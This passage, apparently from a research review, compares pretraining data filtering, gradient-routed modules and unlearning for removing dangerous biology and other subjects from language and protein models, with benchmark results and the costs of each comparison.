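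On multiple-choice medical exams, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores on biology questions and had no visible effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. The small loss in biology could reflect knowledge that medicine and biology share, but it could also come from classifier errors. The classifier disagreed with the researchers' own labels on about 11% of tokens, and those labels were also imperfect.

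The same problem affects unlearning. The forget set for dangerous biology consists of whole research papers, so a positive dot product between the forget and neighbour gradients may partly reflect harmless sentences in those papers. A developer could check this by recomputing the forget gradient on only the tokens that carry dangerous information.

### Text that the filter misses

Labelling errors also leave target text in the training data, and broadening the filter to catch it removes more harmless text. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text and training larger models, but the broader filters raised the loss on the subjects they wanted to keep.

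Masking works better than filtering when some labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would have after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. However, the loss on English was higher with masking than with filtering.

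They explain the result by showing that unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated the weights reserved for Spanish. Once labelled examples have made those weights useful for Spanish, ordinary training tends to keep using them that way.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage on more realistic text in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to each layer for every subject the developer may want to remove. Labelled text on a subject always updates its module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. The developer can later delete the module.

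The models had 800 million weights and were trained on general text, code and scientific papers. The removable subjects were virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Knowledge of a subject was measured by a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss, so a lower ratio on a removed subject means more removal. When half the labels were missing, the average ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85 for filtered models and 0.60 for GRAM. A filtered model is therefore a good reference point only if the filter caught most of the text on the removed subject.

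### Neighbouring subjects in larger models

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the final 50 billion contained more specialised text. The first check flagged documents with at least two terms from a blocklist drawn from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. For some models, a classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless.

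WMDP's questions are too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second test in which the model scored each answer without seeing the others. The table shows the percentage correct on both tests and on general exams. The last column, for general exams, averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

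| Filter in main training, then final phase | WMDP, options shown | WMDP, answers scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist, blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist, blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier in both | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The first filtered model lost 1.7 points on MMLU, while the second lost almost nothing. They differed only in the final phase, where the first model's blocklist removed 9.4% of documents and the second model's combination of blocklist and classifier removed 5.0%. This suggests that the first model's loss came partly from removing harmless documents that contained flagged terms. The gap is small, though, and could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

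These scores show that a model can lack much of the target knowledge and keep nearly all of its knowledge of distant subjects. None of the experiments tests whether a model can lack dangerous biology and still be good at ordinary virology, the ability Zephyr lost after unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues counted high-school and college biology as harmless knowledge worth keeping, but excluded virology and medical genetics because the questions overlapped too much with WMDP. Rathi and Radford included virology questions in their medical target, and Roland and colleagues made virology one of the subjects to remove.

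The choice of removable subjects also limits Roland and colleagues' evidence. Virology, nuclear physics, computer security and a programming language have little in common, so keeping one while removing the others is easier than separating two kinds of virology. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible with any method when the target overlaps heavily with abilities worth keeping.

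### Filtering viral proteins

Biological sequence data allows a cleaner test, because public databases record which organism each protein comes from. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. The broadest filter on the training data removed every viral protein and close relatives from other organisms, about 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11%.

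Filtering barely changed the loss on non-viral proteins, which stayed within 0.008 of the ordinary models' at every size. For models with 650 million weights, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.10 and the broadest raised it by 0.16.

The models' practical abilities followed the same pattern. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and their score was the correlation between this ranking and laboratory measurements. At 3 billion weights, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124. On non-viral proteins, the average correlation rose with model size by 0.231 for the filtered models and 0.232 for the ordinary ones. In another test, the models predicted which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The largest filtered model did 2.8 percentage points worse on viral proteins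 and 0.6 points better on the others.

The nearest neighbours of one viral family are other viruses, so the narrower filters provide a stricter test. When Maiwald and colleagues used these filters, the performance of the 650-million-weight models fell mainly on the families they had removed. It also seemed to fall on a few other families, but most of those had few test sequences, so the estimates are uncertain.

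This is good evidence that removing a subject need not harm similar material when the labels are accurate and the two share little. The second condition may not hold for written virology, where one explanation of how viruses enter cells can help with questions about many viruses. These protein models were also already fairly weak on viral proteins, which limits how much they could lose. The researchers trained only one model per setting.

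### How much a filtered model still knows

Filtered models also give a better idea of when unlearning should stop. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still answered more than a third of the WMDP questions correctly when shown the answer options. This suggests that chance accuracy is too strict a target for unlearning, unless the scores came from dangerous text that the filter missed.

On those questions, circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on dangerous text, scored slightly lower than filtering, but it scored slightly higher when the model evaluated each answer separately. Which model appeared more ignorant would therefore depend on the test, so a fair comparison should match the models on both.

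In a simpler experiment, Roland and colleagues compared unlearning and filtering directly. They trained small models on children's stories with 48 labelled topics and removed up to four. Models trained without a topic still reached an average compute ratio of 0.78 on it, because the other stories contain most of the same language. The ratio was 0.84 after unlearning with MaxEnt, a method that makes a model's predictions on the target as uncertain as possible. Both methods had a ratio of 0.96 on the main set of stories. On the topics the models were meant to keep, filtering scored slightly higher, 0.96 compared with 0.93, but the margins of error overlapped.

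In this case, unlearning did no clear extra damage before any attempt to restore the knowledge, but brief further training brought back nearly all of it, while filtered models gained much less. Filtered language models generally resist such recovery far better than unlearned ones, though Maiwald and colleagues could restore the capability in their filtered protein models with modest resources. If the developer needs the knowledge to stay removed, the unlearned model would need more thorough unlearning before the comparison was fair, and that could do more damage.

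Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues all found that larger filtered models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the target. Because the gap grows with size, experiments on small models are a poor guide to how much target knowledge filtering removes from large ones. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger one also learns facts found only in the target text. They add that a larger filtered model is still better at the removed subjects than a smaller one, so a growing gap doesn't mean that filtered models become safer as they grow.

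### What replaces the removed text

A developer who removes the target text must decide how to use the training time it would have taken. Shilov and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, so their filtered models spent more time on the remaining articles. This is why filtering appeared to improve general knowledge by as much as 10% or 15% more compute would. The exact gains are uncertain because they were estimated by extending the fitted curves beyond the largest ordinary model.

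The weak filter's 7% penalty on adjacent subjects has the same complication. With biology text removed, the model saw about 4% more text on everything else, including medicine and chemistry, and this extra training may have hidden some of the harm from losing biology. If Shilov and colleagues had instead stopped training when the remaining text ran out, the comparison would have exaggerated the harm, because the model would have had less training overall.

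O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents they filtered out with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text similar. This is sensible for building a useful model, but it could make up for damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects by giving it more text about them. The replacement may also have affected abilities unrelated to biology. One filtered model scored 54.1% on a reading test, compared with 47.1% for the ordinary model, and removing knowledge of dangerous biology is unlikely to explain that 7-point gain.

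The right replacement text depends on the question. To show that damage is avoidable for some model, the developer may use any replacement text, because a better-trained filtered model is still a model someone can build. To find out whether knowledge of the target helps with virology, the developer should give both models the same virology text and replace the removed text with text on a distant subject, such as history. If the filtered model then does worse at virology, the missing target text probably caused the loss, provided the filter removed only target text.

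### The cost of the comparison

O'Brien and colleagues' most compute-intensive data filter used less than 1% of the compute that went into training the model. Most of the compute goes into the new training run, and a developer who wants several versions with different knowledge needs one run for each. Anthropic, the AI company that collaborated on GRAM, says this would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. GRAM produced five versions from a single run and came close to the filtered models on both retained and removed subjects. It can therefore approximate the reference point with less compute, though researchers have tested it only up to 5 billion weights.

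Developers could already run a more direct test for unlearning dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and ordinary models, which have the same architecture and nearly the same training. A developer could apply several well-tuned unlearning methods to the ordinary model until it matched a filtered one on both WMDP tests, including after an attempt to recover the knowledge, and then compare the unlearned and filtered models on virology questions that experts had judged harmless. These models answer fewer than half of MMLU's questions correctly, so the test would need enough easy virology questions to detect a loss.

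If the filtered model did better, the difference would be avoidable damage. If the two did equally badly, the cause could be that both capabilities need the same knowledge, or that the blocklist also removed harmless virology. The developer could distinguish these by restoring the harmless passages and retraining the filtered model.
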